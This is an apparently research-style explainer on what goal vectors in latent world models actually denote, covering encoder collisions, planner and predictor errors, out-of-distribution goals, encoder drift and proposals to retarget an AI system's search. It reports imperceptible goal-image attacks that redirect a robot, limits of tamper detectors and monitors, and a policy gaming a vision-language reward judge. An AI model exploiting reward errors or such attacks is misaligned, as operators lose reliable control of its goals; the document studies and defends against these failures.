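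- **A state that the agent can bring about itself.** In the mug world, leaving the mug at 2 and putting the arm at 2 counts as success.

States that the agent can bring about matter most, because the agent moves towards whatever scores well, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing about them. Accidental matches affect where the agent stops and what a lookup in recorded scenes returns, but the agent cannot seek them out. Altered images matter mainly for security, because somebody could tamper with the goal picture or the camera feed. They also show how loosely the encoder ties vectors to things that people recognise.

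The same match can move between these cases. Somebody could put a sticker that reads "cup" in a room, and a robot with a longer arm could reach the lamp switch. The dotted images are unlikely to move in this way, because mild compression or a slight crop of the image file stopped most of them from matching the goal vector. Photographing a printed copy would probably change the image more than that.

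There is less evidence on accidental matches than on constructed ones. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched a large collection of web images for pairs that CLIP scored above 0.8 in similarity and DINO below 0.5, and for pairs with the reverse pattern. CLIP tended to group images with the same kind of object or the same text, while DINO was more sensitive to colour and less sensitive to orientation. A goal encoded with DINO features might therefore accept an object that faces the wrong way, but the comparison didn't involve a robot.

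*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses pairs of similar images in which one detail changes the right answer to a question. The two images' CLIP vectors had an average similarity of 0.95, although people reliably noticed the difference. *UISearch* (2025) found that visibly different software screenshots had an average similarity of 0.94 with one CLIP model and 0.89 with a DINOv2 model, and describes searching by such scores as close to random. If that is right, an agent operating a phone with a screenshot as its goal could stop at a settings page instead of opening a login page.

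But high similarity alone is weak evidence of a collision. If all screenshots share a large common component, every pair will score close to 1, and the small remaining differences may still rank them correctly. The same caution applies to *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), which used the vision encoders of two current models to compare scans and photographs of typical anatomy with rare variants. For nine of ten common questions, the closest typical and atypical images were nearer to each other than the median pair of typical images. However, the closest of many pairs will often be nearer than the median pair. The result shows that the rare cases don't form a separate group, but not that the encoders can't distinguish them.

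### A goal picture that denotes another goal

The clearest evidence that a goal vector can denote something other than what its picture shows comes from Bhosikar and colleagues, who tested LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task. They kept the agent's weights, planner and camera feed the same and altered only the goal picture, too slightly for a person to see. Over 300 episodes, success fell from 87% to 32%. Random noise twice as large left success at 87.7%.

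Each alteration was meant to make the encoder register the block 17 pixels from its place in the picture. With an alteration twice as large as the first, the agent reached the true goal in 21% of episodes. In 65% of episodes, the block ended nearer the false position than the true one, so the planner had not simply become confused. When the researchers instead supplied an unaltered picture of the false goal, the agent reached the true goal in 18% of episodes. An invisible change to the right picture thus had nearly the same effect as replacing it with a picture of the false goal.

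A person looking at the altered picture would say that the block belonged in its original place. But a probe trained only on unaltered pictures decoded a position closer to the false one in 73% of scenes, even with the smaller alteration. The robot's behaviour matched the probe's output rather than the picture, so for this planner the vector denoted the false position. An operator who checked only the photograph would have approved the goal, but decoding the vector would probably have revealed the error, so it is worth decoding the vector even when the source picture is available.

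Random noise moved the vector by at most 0.42, but registering the block at a false position takes a shift of 7 to 18. Random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so a robustness test that uses it gives little evidence of what a deliberate search could find.

Success rates are also an unreliable measure of how far a goal has moved. On the cube task, the larger alteration closed 97% of the squared distance to the false goal's vector, yet success fell only from 70% to 53%. In 73% of those episodes, the cube already started close enough to its target to count as a success. The researchers had generous access, with the encoder's weights and a simulator in which they could draw the false scene. They did not test altered objects in front of a real camera.

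### A planner searches for false matches too

A planner can find false matches even without an attacker, because it already searches for the plan that scores best. LeWorldModel's planner scores 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total. If one candidate in 1,000 ends in a false match, and the candidates are independent, each search would include about nine false matches, and only about one search in 8,000 would include none.

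The candidates are not independent, because each round draws new plans near the best ones so far. If a false match gets into the best 30 early, later rounds produce more plans like it, but the search may never come near a false match when the early rounds settle on good plans. Even if the search finds one, it causes harm only if the planner ranks it above the correct plans.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens by running the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round and recording whether it worked. With DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. At round 30, the planner's plans failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in earlier rounds.

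These failures came from the predictor, not from encoder collisions. When Tian and colleagues encoded the pictures of where the agent actually ended up, the distance to the goal rose after round 11, so the scoring rule correctly rated the outcomes as poor. In the recordings used to train the model, the stored positions changed by only half as much as the agent moved in the pictures. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would carry the agent, and the planner found plans that exploited this error. After the researchers corrected the stored positions and trained the model further, the success rate was 82%.

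In Zeng and colleagues' run with the 10 cm miss, by contrast, the real outcome itself scored well. Only that kind of failure shows that the goal vector means something unintended.

Longer searches don't always make plans worse. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. Still, a low predicted distance isn't enough evidence that a plan reaches the physical goal, because optimisation favours plans whose distance from the goal the model underestimates. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion.

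### Training on a reward with wrong states in it

A planner searches anew at each decision, whereas reinforcement learning searches over thousands of attempts and stores the result in the policy's weights. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model's yes-or-no output on each attempt as the only reward. Predicted reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. The model often output yes too early, for instance while the arm was still picking up the nut, and the policy learned to produce attempts that triggered this output.

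This experiment shows how training can exploit a scoring rule that accepts some wrong states. It doesn't show what any goal vector denotes, because the judge is a model that watches a video. Baumli and colleagues, who computed reward by comparing images with sentences, had found that the computed and true rewards rose together. Whether an agent exploits an error seems to depend on how easily it can reach the wrong states, and an arm that has to pick up a nut reaches one on the way.

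Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the instruction that the judging model receives. A second model proposes new wordings, and the system keeps a wording if it scores better on a few expert demonstrations, using

score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

On a task with a can, the original instruction led the model to answer yes on 26.1% of the clips that showed an unfinished task. The new instruction led to no such errors, but the model recognised only 68.8% of true successes, down from 100%. The formula allows this, since even an instruction that made the model answer no to everything would score 1.000, and the chosen one scores about 1.007. The trade is sensible for training, because a missed success slows learning, while a false one gives the policy a wrong target.

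Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better on most tasks, and on a real robot putting a lid on a pot, they matched policies trained with a hand-made success test. But the zero was measured on three expert demonstrations, and a policy in training makes many attempts that look nothing like an expert's. The rewritten instructions can also mislead people about the goal. One described a blue stick as red because that wording made the model's verdicts more accurate.

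### What the defences leave open

One defence is to train the encoder on deliberately altered images, which makes its metamers easier for people to recognise. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), this helped more than the other remedies that Feather and colleagues tried. None of the remedies closed the gap between people and networks. Feather and colleagues also found that how recognisable a network's metamers are is separate from how easily small changes fool it. An encoder that resists invisible changes to a goal picture may therefore still match that picture to noise.

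Another option is to require two encoders to agree. Dotted images made for OpenCLIP fooled DINOv3 only 0.6% of the time, and even a CLIP model that divides images into larger patches only 1.1% of the time. Feather and colleagues found that people tend to recognise the metamers that other networks recognise, so a second network is an easy way to screen for nonsense. But a search can aim at several encoders at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) did this with groups of about four networks. Groups of convolutional networks, an older design, gave recognisable images. Ordinary transformers, the design behind LeWorldModel's encoder and DINOv2, gave images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Agreement among several transformers therefore doesn't guarantee that a person would agree.

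Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* that altered photographs could send a navigation system that relies on CLIP along a completely different route. They could reliably detect the altered photographs because adding noise changed their vectors much more than those of unaltered photographs. Detectors that look for tampering wouldn't flag a real scene that matches the goal vector by accident. Bhosikar and colleagues also warn that attackers who know about a detector routinely get around it.

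LeWorldModel's own monitor compares each new camera frame with the model's prediction. It detected every isolated altered frame, but only about half of the clips in which all the frames were altered consistently. It can't detect an altered goal picture, because the model never predicts the goal. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest defences, including comparing the goal picture's vector with that of the first camera frame, but they tested none of them.

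Tian and colleagues' defence addresses prediction errors. A small network infers the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 76%, compared with 61% for a penalty on disagreement between five predictors and 52% for keeping actions within the range of the training data. It brought no significant gain to planners that rarely lost solved problems, and one of these planners dropped from 67% to 52%. It also can't detect a true encoder collision, where the arm can reach a wrong state that matches the goal vector, because the predicted movement then agrees with the actions.

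For collisions that the agent can reach, a person with a simulator can run the search before the agent does:

1. Describe the intended set in quantities that the simulator reports, such as the block's position.
2. Run the agent's own planner on the goal vector from many starting points, and carry out its plan after every round.
3. Encode a picture of each real outcome and score it with the agent's rule.
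4. Keep the outcomes that score as well as a true success but lie outside the intended set.

A single wrong state that matches the goal vector proves that the goal covers more states than the person wanted. Finding none only limits how common these false matches can be. If 27,000 independent random plans produce no false match, a person can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 9,000. At a rate just under that, a planner that scores 9,000 candidates per decision would still meet about one false match each time, on average.

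## Testing goals outside the training data

A search for false matches covers only the states testers can produce, usually with the simulator or recordings that supplied the training data. In conditions unlike that data, a goal vector that passed every test can stop denoting the same states. Four possible faults need separate checks: the vector may match nothing the agent can reach, the encoder may never have processed the goal scene, the room may look different, or the encoder may have changed since the vector was stored.

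### Vectors that match no reachable state

A goal vector encoded from a photograph matches at least the state in the photograph. But Director's manager builds its goal vectors from codes, and Nair and colleagues draw theirs at random, so these vectors may not match any state. In the mug world, if the shelf starts at 0, the goal vector (4, −6) would put the arm at −2, off the end of the shelf. The closest real state, with the mug at 4 and the arm at 0, has a vector 6 away from the goal, so with a tolerance of 2.5 the scored set is empty. A planner that only ranks outcomes would still move the arm to 0 and stop there, without reporting that no state matches the goal.

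A vector can also match a real state that has become unreachable. Suppose the arm can push the mug only to the right, and the mug is already at 7. The vector (4, 6) still denotes a state with the mug at about 4, but the arm can't move the mug back there.

Zhao and colleagues, who treat a target as an embedding g that represents a set of states, define both cases exactly. They pair g with a function that equals 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others. Let D be the number of steps until an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π first enters the set. The target is feasible within τ steps if

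p(D_π(s, g) ≤ τ) > 0

Feasibility depends on the target, the starting state and the policy. A target's set of states may include states that the agent can reach, states that don't exist in its world, and real states that it can't reach from where it is. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing the infeasible states from the set doesn't change the target's feasibility, so a target is infeasible only if every state in its set is infeasible.

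This makes feasibility a weak guarantee. If the mug is at 6 and the arm at 2, the encoder output is 2 away from (4, 6), which is within the tolerance, so the target counts as feasible even though the mug can never return to 4.

To measure how often planners pursue infeasible targets, Zhao and colleagues built a grid world in which they could compute whether each target was feasible. The agent crosses a field of lava, collects a sword and a shield, and fights a monster. It can't drop either item, so once it has the sword, every state without the sword is unreachable. For example, a picture of the agent empty-handed shows a valid state that the agent can no longer reach. A picture with no agent in it is an impossible target because it doesn't match any state. The network that proposed targets to the planner produced impossible ones about 3% of the time and unreachable ones about 5%.

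Their remedy is a second network, the feasibility evaluator, which estimates D by the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the state one step after s. The term D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ belongs to the target's set and infinite if the episode ended outside it. For a target that no state satisfies, the 0 never occurs, so every update pushes the estimate up. The evaluator outputs a histogram over numbers of steps, and the agent uses it to decide which targets to reject. The histogram had 16 bins in the experiments, so the evaluator can't distinguish a state 20 steps away from an impossible one.

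The choice of training examples matters as much as the rule. With hindsight relabelling alone, the evaluator would never be trained on an impossible target. Zhao and colleagues took half of the targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the proposing network itself. An agent might collect the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. Pairing a state from the first episode with a target from the second teaches the evaluator that an agent holding only the sword can't reach a state where it holds only the shield.

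With the evaluator attached, a planner called Skipper chose both impossible and unreachable targets significantly less often. Zhao and colleagues plot this drop during training but give no overall percentage. With the evaluator, Skipper also did better on new layouts after training on 50. Another planner, LEAP, builds a chain of subgoals, so one infeasible subgoal ruins the plan. If 8% of proposals were infeasible and LEAP drew three at random, 22% of its chains would contain at least one infeasible subgoal. The share could be higher in practice, because LEAP searches for the shortest chain, which can favour infeasible subgoals that appear to save steps. In a simpler world without the sword and shield, the evaluator significantly reduced the share of impossible subgoals in LEAP's chains.

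These worlds are small, and each target in the main experiments looked like a picture of one state. For a robot whose goal is a list of numbers, somebody must first decide which states count as reaching the goal. Zhao and colleagues sketch how to do this for DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined sequences, but report only preliminary tests. Even a perfect evaluator would show only that the agent can reach the states being scored, which may not include any of the intended ones.

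The average of several vectors that denote possible states may not denote any possible state. On the ring that Touati and Ollivier encode by cosine and sine, two opposite positions have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average, (0, 0), is at distance 1 from every position, so a planner that pursues it rates all positions equally. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) describes the same problem in a network that predicts a goal vector from a description of the target without access to the current scene. The network's best prediction is an average over many scenes, which may not match the vector of any scene. Giving the network the current scene narrows the average to that scene's possible futures.

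A person can screen for impossible vectors by comparing the goal vector's distance to the nearest recorded vector with the same distance for ordinary held-out pictures. This test doesn't catch real states that have become unreachable, because the recordings may well contain them. Detecting those states requires an evaluator that takes the current state into account.

### Goal states missing from the recordings

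A goal can be a real, reachable state, shown in an accurate image, and still fall outside the encoder's training data. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in FourRooms, a grid 13 cells wide. The recorded episodes ended as soon as the agent reached the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps began with the agent on the goal cell.

The trained model predicted the next state well, stayed accurate over longer sequences, and allowed a decoder to recover the agent's position to within about 0.005 cells. But for the goal cell, the decoded position was off by 10.5 cells. No imagined plan could end at the goal, and planning succeeded in 0% of attempts.

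Li and colleagues then let the agent that collected the recordings walk through the goal without ending the episode. Planning success rose to 100% in every training run of both model versions they tested, while the usual metrics stayed the same. Those metrics average over the recorded states, so states missing from the recordings don't affect them.

Including the goal cell in an average might not have revealed the problem either. With 99 cells decoded to within 0.005 and one cell 10.5 off, the mean error is about 0.11 cells, which looks excellent. The check therefore has to treat each goal separately:

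1. Encode the goal picture and decode the quantities that matter, such as the object's position.
2. Compare them with the true values for that one scene.
3. Count how many recorded steps start from a state close to the goal, and collect more if there are few or none.

Step 3 also matters for robots, because the finished scene may be the rarest one in the data if demonstrators stop recording once the task is done.

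A novelty detector could automate part of this. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds one to a planner built on DINOv2 features. The detector checks each predicted state, and the planner penalizes plans that lead away from familiar states. The paper uses the detector only on predicted states, but applying it to the goal vector might have flagged the FourRooms goal before planning began.

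New goals can also expose faults outside the encoder. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on goals unlike those in their training data. Some of its models take the true state as input instead of the encoder's output, and their predictions and plans still get worse on the new goals. A failure on an unfamiliar goal therefore doesn't prove that the goal vector is wrong. The decoding step above tests the vector without using the predictor.

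### The same task in a changed scene

Lighting, walls and furniture can change while the task stays the same. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) measured how such changes affect planning on the block-pushing task Push-T. PLDM is another latent world model.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
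| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |

LeWorldModel and PLDM lost almost all their successes when the background colour changed, even though the colour has no bearing on where the block should go. A new agent shape halved LeWorldModel's success rate but left PLDM's unchanged. Changing size or shape also affects how the agent pushes, so those results reflect physics as well as appearance. Prediction error was a poor substitute for these tests, because Maes and colleagues found that the errors on successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

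In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) tested DINO-WM in a maze and changed only the background. DINO-WM normally succeeded 80% of the time. A slight change reduced that rate by a tenth, and a strong colour gradient reduced it by two fifths. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, drifting coloured dots reduced its success rate by three quarters, although similar dots had hardly affected it in the maze.

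To find out how far the goal vector itself moves, a person can render the same state twice, with the old and the new appearance, and compute

shift = distance between the two vectors / typical distance between unrelated scenes

A shift of 0 means the change does not affect the encoding, and a shift near 1 means it moves the encoding about as far as switching to an unrelated scene would. *The Right Future for Action (2026)* used this kind of ratio to compare learned states whose training targets came from different encoders. States trained on V-JEPA 2 moved least under all seven changes, which included new textures, new lighting and blur. States trained on DINOv2 or on the geometry network VGGT moved much farther under texture changes and blur.

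The ratio is easier to interpret alongside the values for changes that do matter. In Bhosikar and colleagues' measurements, moving the Push-T block 16 pixels gives LeWorldModel a shift of 0.59. The redrawn floor that spoiled their two-joint arm task gives a shift of about 0.75, if unrelated scenes in that task are also about 20 apart.

But the size of a shift does not determine the harm. Suppose the encoder's output is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the appearance, f = u(state) + v(appearance). The squared distance to a goal picture is then

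‖u(s) − u(g) + c‖², where c = v(appearance now) − v(appearance in the goal picture)

If someone took the goal picture under today's conditions, c is zero and the appearance cancels out. If c is nonzero but perpendicular to every direction in which the state can change the vector, it adds the same constant to every score. A planner that ranks outcomes then makes the same choices, but a rule with a fixed tolerance may reject every outcome. If c lies along the direction in which the mug moves the vector, the best-scoring position changes. For example, if evening light adds 1 to the first number in the mug world, a goal picture taken in the evening with the mug at 4 gives (5, 6), and in daylight the agent moves the mug to 5.

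Experiments show that small visual changes can do the most harm. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) reports tests of agents in simulated houses. Changing the goal object's appearance altered the image's colours by only about one grey level on average, but cut the success rate of an agent trained by reinforcement learning from 94% to 58%. New lighting and a new sky each altered the colours by about five grey levels, and the success rate was 95% with the new lighting and 75% with the new sky.

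A person therefore has to check the ranking as well as the shift, by re-rendering both the goal and a set of labelled states and repeating the ordering test from the one-factor experiments. It also helps to change the two pictures separately. In the run where Zeng and colleagues rescued a failed plan by restoring the scene's original appearance, they restored the current image and the goal image together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the failure. Four runs would show it:

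| Goal picture | Camera image | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| old appearance | old appearance | the fault lies elsewhere |
| old appearance | new appearance | the two pictures don't match, or the model can't handle the new appearance |
| new appearance | new appearance | the model can't handle the new appearance |
| new appearance | old appearance | the two pictures don't match, or the encoder misreads the new goal picture |

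If only the mixed runs fail, the operator can fix the problem by taking a new goal picture.

Training can reduce sensitivity to background changes. Toso and colleagues add a small encoder on top of DINOv2 that places two scenes close together when the model predicts similar next states for them. In the maze, background changes then did not lower the success rate on average. On Push-T, the new model succeeded less often than DINO-WM on the original background (36% vs. 48%) but more often on average across the changed ones (roughly 33% vs. 25%). They ran only 50 episodes per condition, so a single episode shifts the success rate by two percentage points and small differences mean little.

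As with the noise theorem of Park and colleagues, the price is that nobody can ask for the lamp to be on. (The theorem in any case describes an ideal representation and not a trained network's output for an unfamiliar picture.)

*Attacca* (2026) uses its training examples to teach the agent which differences to ignore. The agent plays Minecraft and gets its goal as a picture, such as one of a cow. In ordinary training, the goal picture comes from the same world as the training recording, so the agent can succeed by matching the terrain instead of finding the cow. *Attacca* takes the goal picture from a different world, where only the cow matches. The paper tests each of two tasks with four goal pictures that have different backgrounds. Depending on the task and picture, Attacca succeeded in 68 to 96% of episodes, and an existing agent, ROCKET-2, in 8 to 28%. Attacca's range combines both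 tasks, so it doesn't show how much the background still affects success.

Alarms can detect some changes while the agent is running. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) added one to DINO-WM and tested it on 113 altered set-ups of two tasks, including rotations and changes of gain. The alarm detected all of them, 104 within the first block of actions, and gave no false alarms in the unaltered runs held out for testing. Correcting for the detected change raised success on one set of Push-T alterations from 54% to 72%, close to the 78% success rate of unaltered runs. But this kind of alarm monitors the results of the agent's movements, so it can't detect that the goal picture was taken in different light.

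### An encoder that goes on learning

Some agents retrain their encoder as they explore. The stored numbers of a goal vector then stay the same while the states they denote change. In the mug world, suppose somebody stored (4, 6) when the encoder output was (m, 3a), and further training changes that output:

| New encoder output | State that the stored vector (4, 6) now denotes | Vector of the original goal picture now |
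|---|---|---|
| (m + 2, 3a) | mug at 2, arm at 2 | (6, 6) |
| (3a, m) | mug at 6, arm at 1.3 | (6, 4) |
| (2m, 3a) | mug at 2, arm at 2 | (8, 6) |

The training loss may show nothing, because an encoder and its decoder can change together and rebuild images as well as before.

In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) build on the method of Nair and colleagues and distinguish two kinds of drift. The meaning of the policy's input vectors keeps changing, which makes learning unstable. The encoder's training images also keep changing as the agent reaches new places. Castanet and colleagues try to prevent the first kind of drift and encourage the second, because an encoder trained only on familiar places can't represent others.

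To steady the policy's input, some systems give it vectors from a delayed copy of the encoder while the current encoder keeps learning. A vector keeps its meaning as long as the copy stays the same but may lose it when the copy is updated. Other systems update the copy a little at every step, which also slows the drift in meaning without stopping it. Li and colleagues do this with the copy that supplies their training targets, keeping 99.6% of its old weights each time. At that rate, if the main encoder stopped changing, the difference between the two sets of weights would halve in about 173 steps.

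Castanet and colleagues train a network that gives extra weight to images the encoder represents poorly, to broaden what the encoder learns. In four mazes and a task with a robot arm confined by walls, their agent learned to reach significantly more of the test positions than the original method. The extra weight might help with rare goal states, but it can't help with a state like the FourRooms goal, because there are no recordings of it to weight.

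The meaning of a goal vector can also drift after training. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) describes a method that updates world models during use to cope with blur, darkness or changed objects. Some versions of the method update the encoder as well as the predictor. A goal vector stored in the morning could therefore denote different world states by the afternoon, and the agent would pursue something else even though nobody edited the goal.

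No experiment described here measured how far a stored goal's meaning drifts, but a fixed set of reference pictures would make it possible:

1. Save the goal picture along with the goal vector, and record which version of the encoder produced the vector.
2. Choose some hundreds of pictures with known states, including near misses and states that a person would reject.
3. After every update, encode all of them again, together with the goal picture.
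4. Rank the reference pictures by their score against the stored vector and against the newly encoded goal, and compare both rankings with the one from before the update.

Steps 3 and 4 separate two problems. For the first two encoders in the table, encoding the goal picture again restores the original ranking exactly. For (2m, 3a), re-encoding returns the mug's goal position to 4 but doesn't restore the ranking, because an error in the mug's position now adds four times as much to the squared distance. The scored set has changed shape, so somebody has to choose the tolerance again. Measuring how far the vectors moved wouldn't show this difference, since swapping the two numbers moves every vector but changes no comparisons.

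Goals drawn at random have no original picture to encode again after the encoder is updated. A person could instead decode each vector into a picture before the update, save it, and encode it afterwards, but the new vector would reflect any details the decoder added. The reference set also covers only the scored set, not the policy's behavior. Because the policy learned from the old encoder's vectors, an operator should also run it on a few reference goals to see where it ends up.

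### Situations that nobody can sample yet

All these checks compare the goal vector with existing data, such as recorded states, re-rendered scenes or reference pictures. More data from the same source doesn't cover situations that the source leaves out. Ten times as many FourRooms recordings would still have contained no step from the goal, because every episode ended there, and a held-out test set from the same source would have had the same gap. The bound from 27,000 random plans also holds only for starting points, rooms and objects like those in the sample.

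Simulators let people vary scenes deliberately, but only in ways they have thought of and programmed. Even these variations combine into more scenes than the tests cover. Ten factors with five settings each give about 9.8 million scenes, and changing one factor at a time from a baseline covers only 41 of them. An encoder could pass all 41 tests and still confuse a mug with its shadow when low evening light falls on a dark shelf.

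A novelty detector may flag an unfamiliar scene without needing a list of factors, but it can't determine which states the goal vector denotes there. If it works from encoded scenes, it also misses whatever the encoder drops. In the mug world, the encoder gives a lamp that has caught fire the same vector as a lamp that is off.

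## Changing the goal and judging whether the input can be trusted

An operator can replace a goal vector in a moment, but how much control this gives them depends on how well they can predict which states the agent will then pursue. Some researchers hope to make far more capable AI systems safe by giving them a replaceable goal, and their plans also depend on operators being able to predict this.

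### Pointing a search at a chosen target

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, describes how people could change a trained AI system's goal if they had excellent tools for understanding its internals. The method assumes that the system picks its actions by a general search, a process that takes in a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it, and that its internal concepts are close to the ones people use. Someone could then find the concept for the target they want, such as "what the user intends", find the search process, and set that concept as its goal. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

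Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means choosing the right objective, from inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue it. Wentworth argues that setting the search's target directly would leave only the outer problem.

RoboJEPA's planner already meets part of this description. Its engineers wrote the search themselves and know where it gets its target. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* divides retargeting into locating the goal and changing its content. Changing the content requires knowing which encoding inside the agent corresponds to the desired goal. An explicit goal input settles where the goal is located but not which encoding to put there.

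Yann LeCun also wants engineers to build the search in from the start. The planner he describes in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) works much like RoboJEPA's and minimises a cost with two parts. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which are meant to be immutable, penalise unsafe predicted states anywhere along the way. In his slides, LeCun calls such systems controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (further training to adjust a finished model's behaviour). In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that language models rely on fine-tuning.

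LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop this approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). AMI Labs says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails".

Guardrails apply to the whole predicted path, so unlike a set of acceptable final states, they can rule out carrying a full mug over a laptop.

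But somebody still has to find out which world states each objective denotes. LeCun's task objective compares encoded states, so its scored set may differ from the intended set. A guardrail's scored set is the states it treats as unsafe. If the encoder doesn't record whether a mug is full, a guardrail computed from its output must either forbid every mug above the laptop or allow them all. If the encoder keeps learning, the guardrail's meaning can change even when the guardrail itself is immutable.

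The planner's search can also favor plans that the guardrail wrongly judges safe. Suppose the guardrail misses a random 1% of unsafe plans, and the planner considers 9,000 plans, of which 2,000 pass over the laptop. About 20 of those 2,000 will look safe. If the shortest route goes over the laptop, these 20 may be among the best-scoring plans.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* defends a modified version of LeCun's architecture. It concedes that a component meant to keep the agent altruistic could fail, but argues that training on human feedback isn't provably safe either. That is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it gives up most of what "safe by design" seems to promise.

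### Shortcuts built for the old goal

In the comments under Wentworth's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that trained systems would contain a general search. Searching through many plans takes a lot of computation, and training favours rules of thumb that need less. A system might still compare ten plans or a million, but its behaviour would depend mostly on which plans it generated, and changing the target might not change how it generates them.

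Shah illustrates the point with A*, a standard route-finding method that saves time by using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance from each point. Suppose the goal is to have a mug at position 4 on a shelf, and the heuristic is the mug's distance from position 4. If someone changes the goal to position 1 but keeps the heuristic, then with the mug at 3 the heuristic gives 1 when the true distance is 2, and moving the mug away from the goal to 4 lowers the estimate to 0. The operator has to replace the heuristic as well as the goal.

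Wentworth replies that a system can generate heuristics for any goal by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal, wherever the goal is. Such heuristics depend on the environment, not on a particular goal. Another commenter objects that if someone retargeted the chess engine Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its specialised estimates of who is winning would not help.

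Wentworth and Shah came to agree in part. Wentworth imagined a system whose search calls itself on smaller problems, and proposed replacing only the goal of the outermost call. Shah found this architecture plausible but still expected real systems to be more specialised. Wentworth agreed that the main work would be specifying the problem, and possibly the subgoals and heuristics.

Shah's worry applies more to some agents with goal vectors than to others. *V-JEPA 2* starts its search from random actions, so it has no shortcuts left over from an earlier goal. But fixes that help such planners reach distant goals, such as aiming at frames from recordings, bring shortcuts back. If an operator then sets a goal unlike anything in those recordings, the agent may behave wrongly even if the goal vector is good. A goal-conditioned policy is more exposed because it learned all its behaviour from its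 training goals.

### Writing the target in the agent's concepts

Wentworth expects that setting the target will be more like writing it in the agent's internal language than picking a concept from a list. A person's goal concerns things in that person's picture of the world, such as mugs, and the operator has to point the agent at whatever corresponds to them in the agent's representation, if anything does. This difficulty is known as the pointers problem.

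Suppose every mug in the training recordings was white and every other object was dark. Training gives the encoder no reason to separate mugs from other white objects. A goal vector for "mug on the shelf" will pass every test with those objects, but it will also match a white candle on the shelf. If the encoder later learns to tell mugs from candles, the old target could come to represent "mug", "white object" or something in between, and the original recordings don't determine which. Wentworth acknowledges that a target may stop working when a system's concepts change, and suggests resetting it regularly during training.

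The problem would be smaller if learning systems tended to arrive at the concepts people use. Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far from that part. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are such summaries, and many kinds of mind arrive at approximately the same ones.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which such concepts can be translated. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about their observations but use different hidden variables. One agent's variable can always be expressed in the other's terms if it accounts for all the correlations between parts of the observations and can be worked out from different parts separately.

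For example, suppose two cameras both show a mug. Either image alone reveals the mug's position, and once an agent knows the position, one image gives no further information about the other. The position therefore meets both conditions and is translatable. If only one camera can see a lamp, the other image doesn't reveal the lamp's position, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its position is translatable.

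The theorem guarantees that a translation exists. A later version of *Natural Latents* (2025) points out that the agents still have to work out which words go with which variables. The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, which isn't true of a person who can see the lamp and an encoder that leaves it out.

Huh and colleagues made a similar claim about neural networks in 2024. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks improve, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The usual test uses 1,024 captioned pictures. Researchers find each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image network's representations and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language network's, then measure how much the two lists overlap. In the original study, better language models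 had more overlap with image networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. Several standard measures rate wider networks as more similar even when their outputs are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which picture went with which caption and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend in measures of overall structure then largely disappeared. The neighbour lists still agreed, but the distances between neighbours did not.

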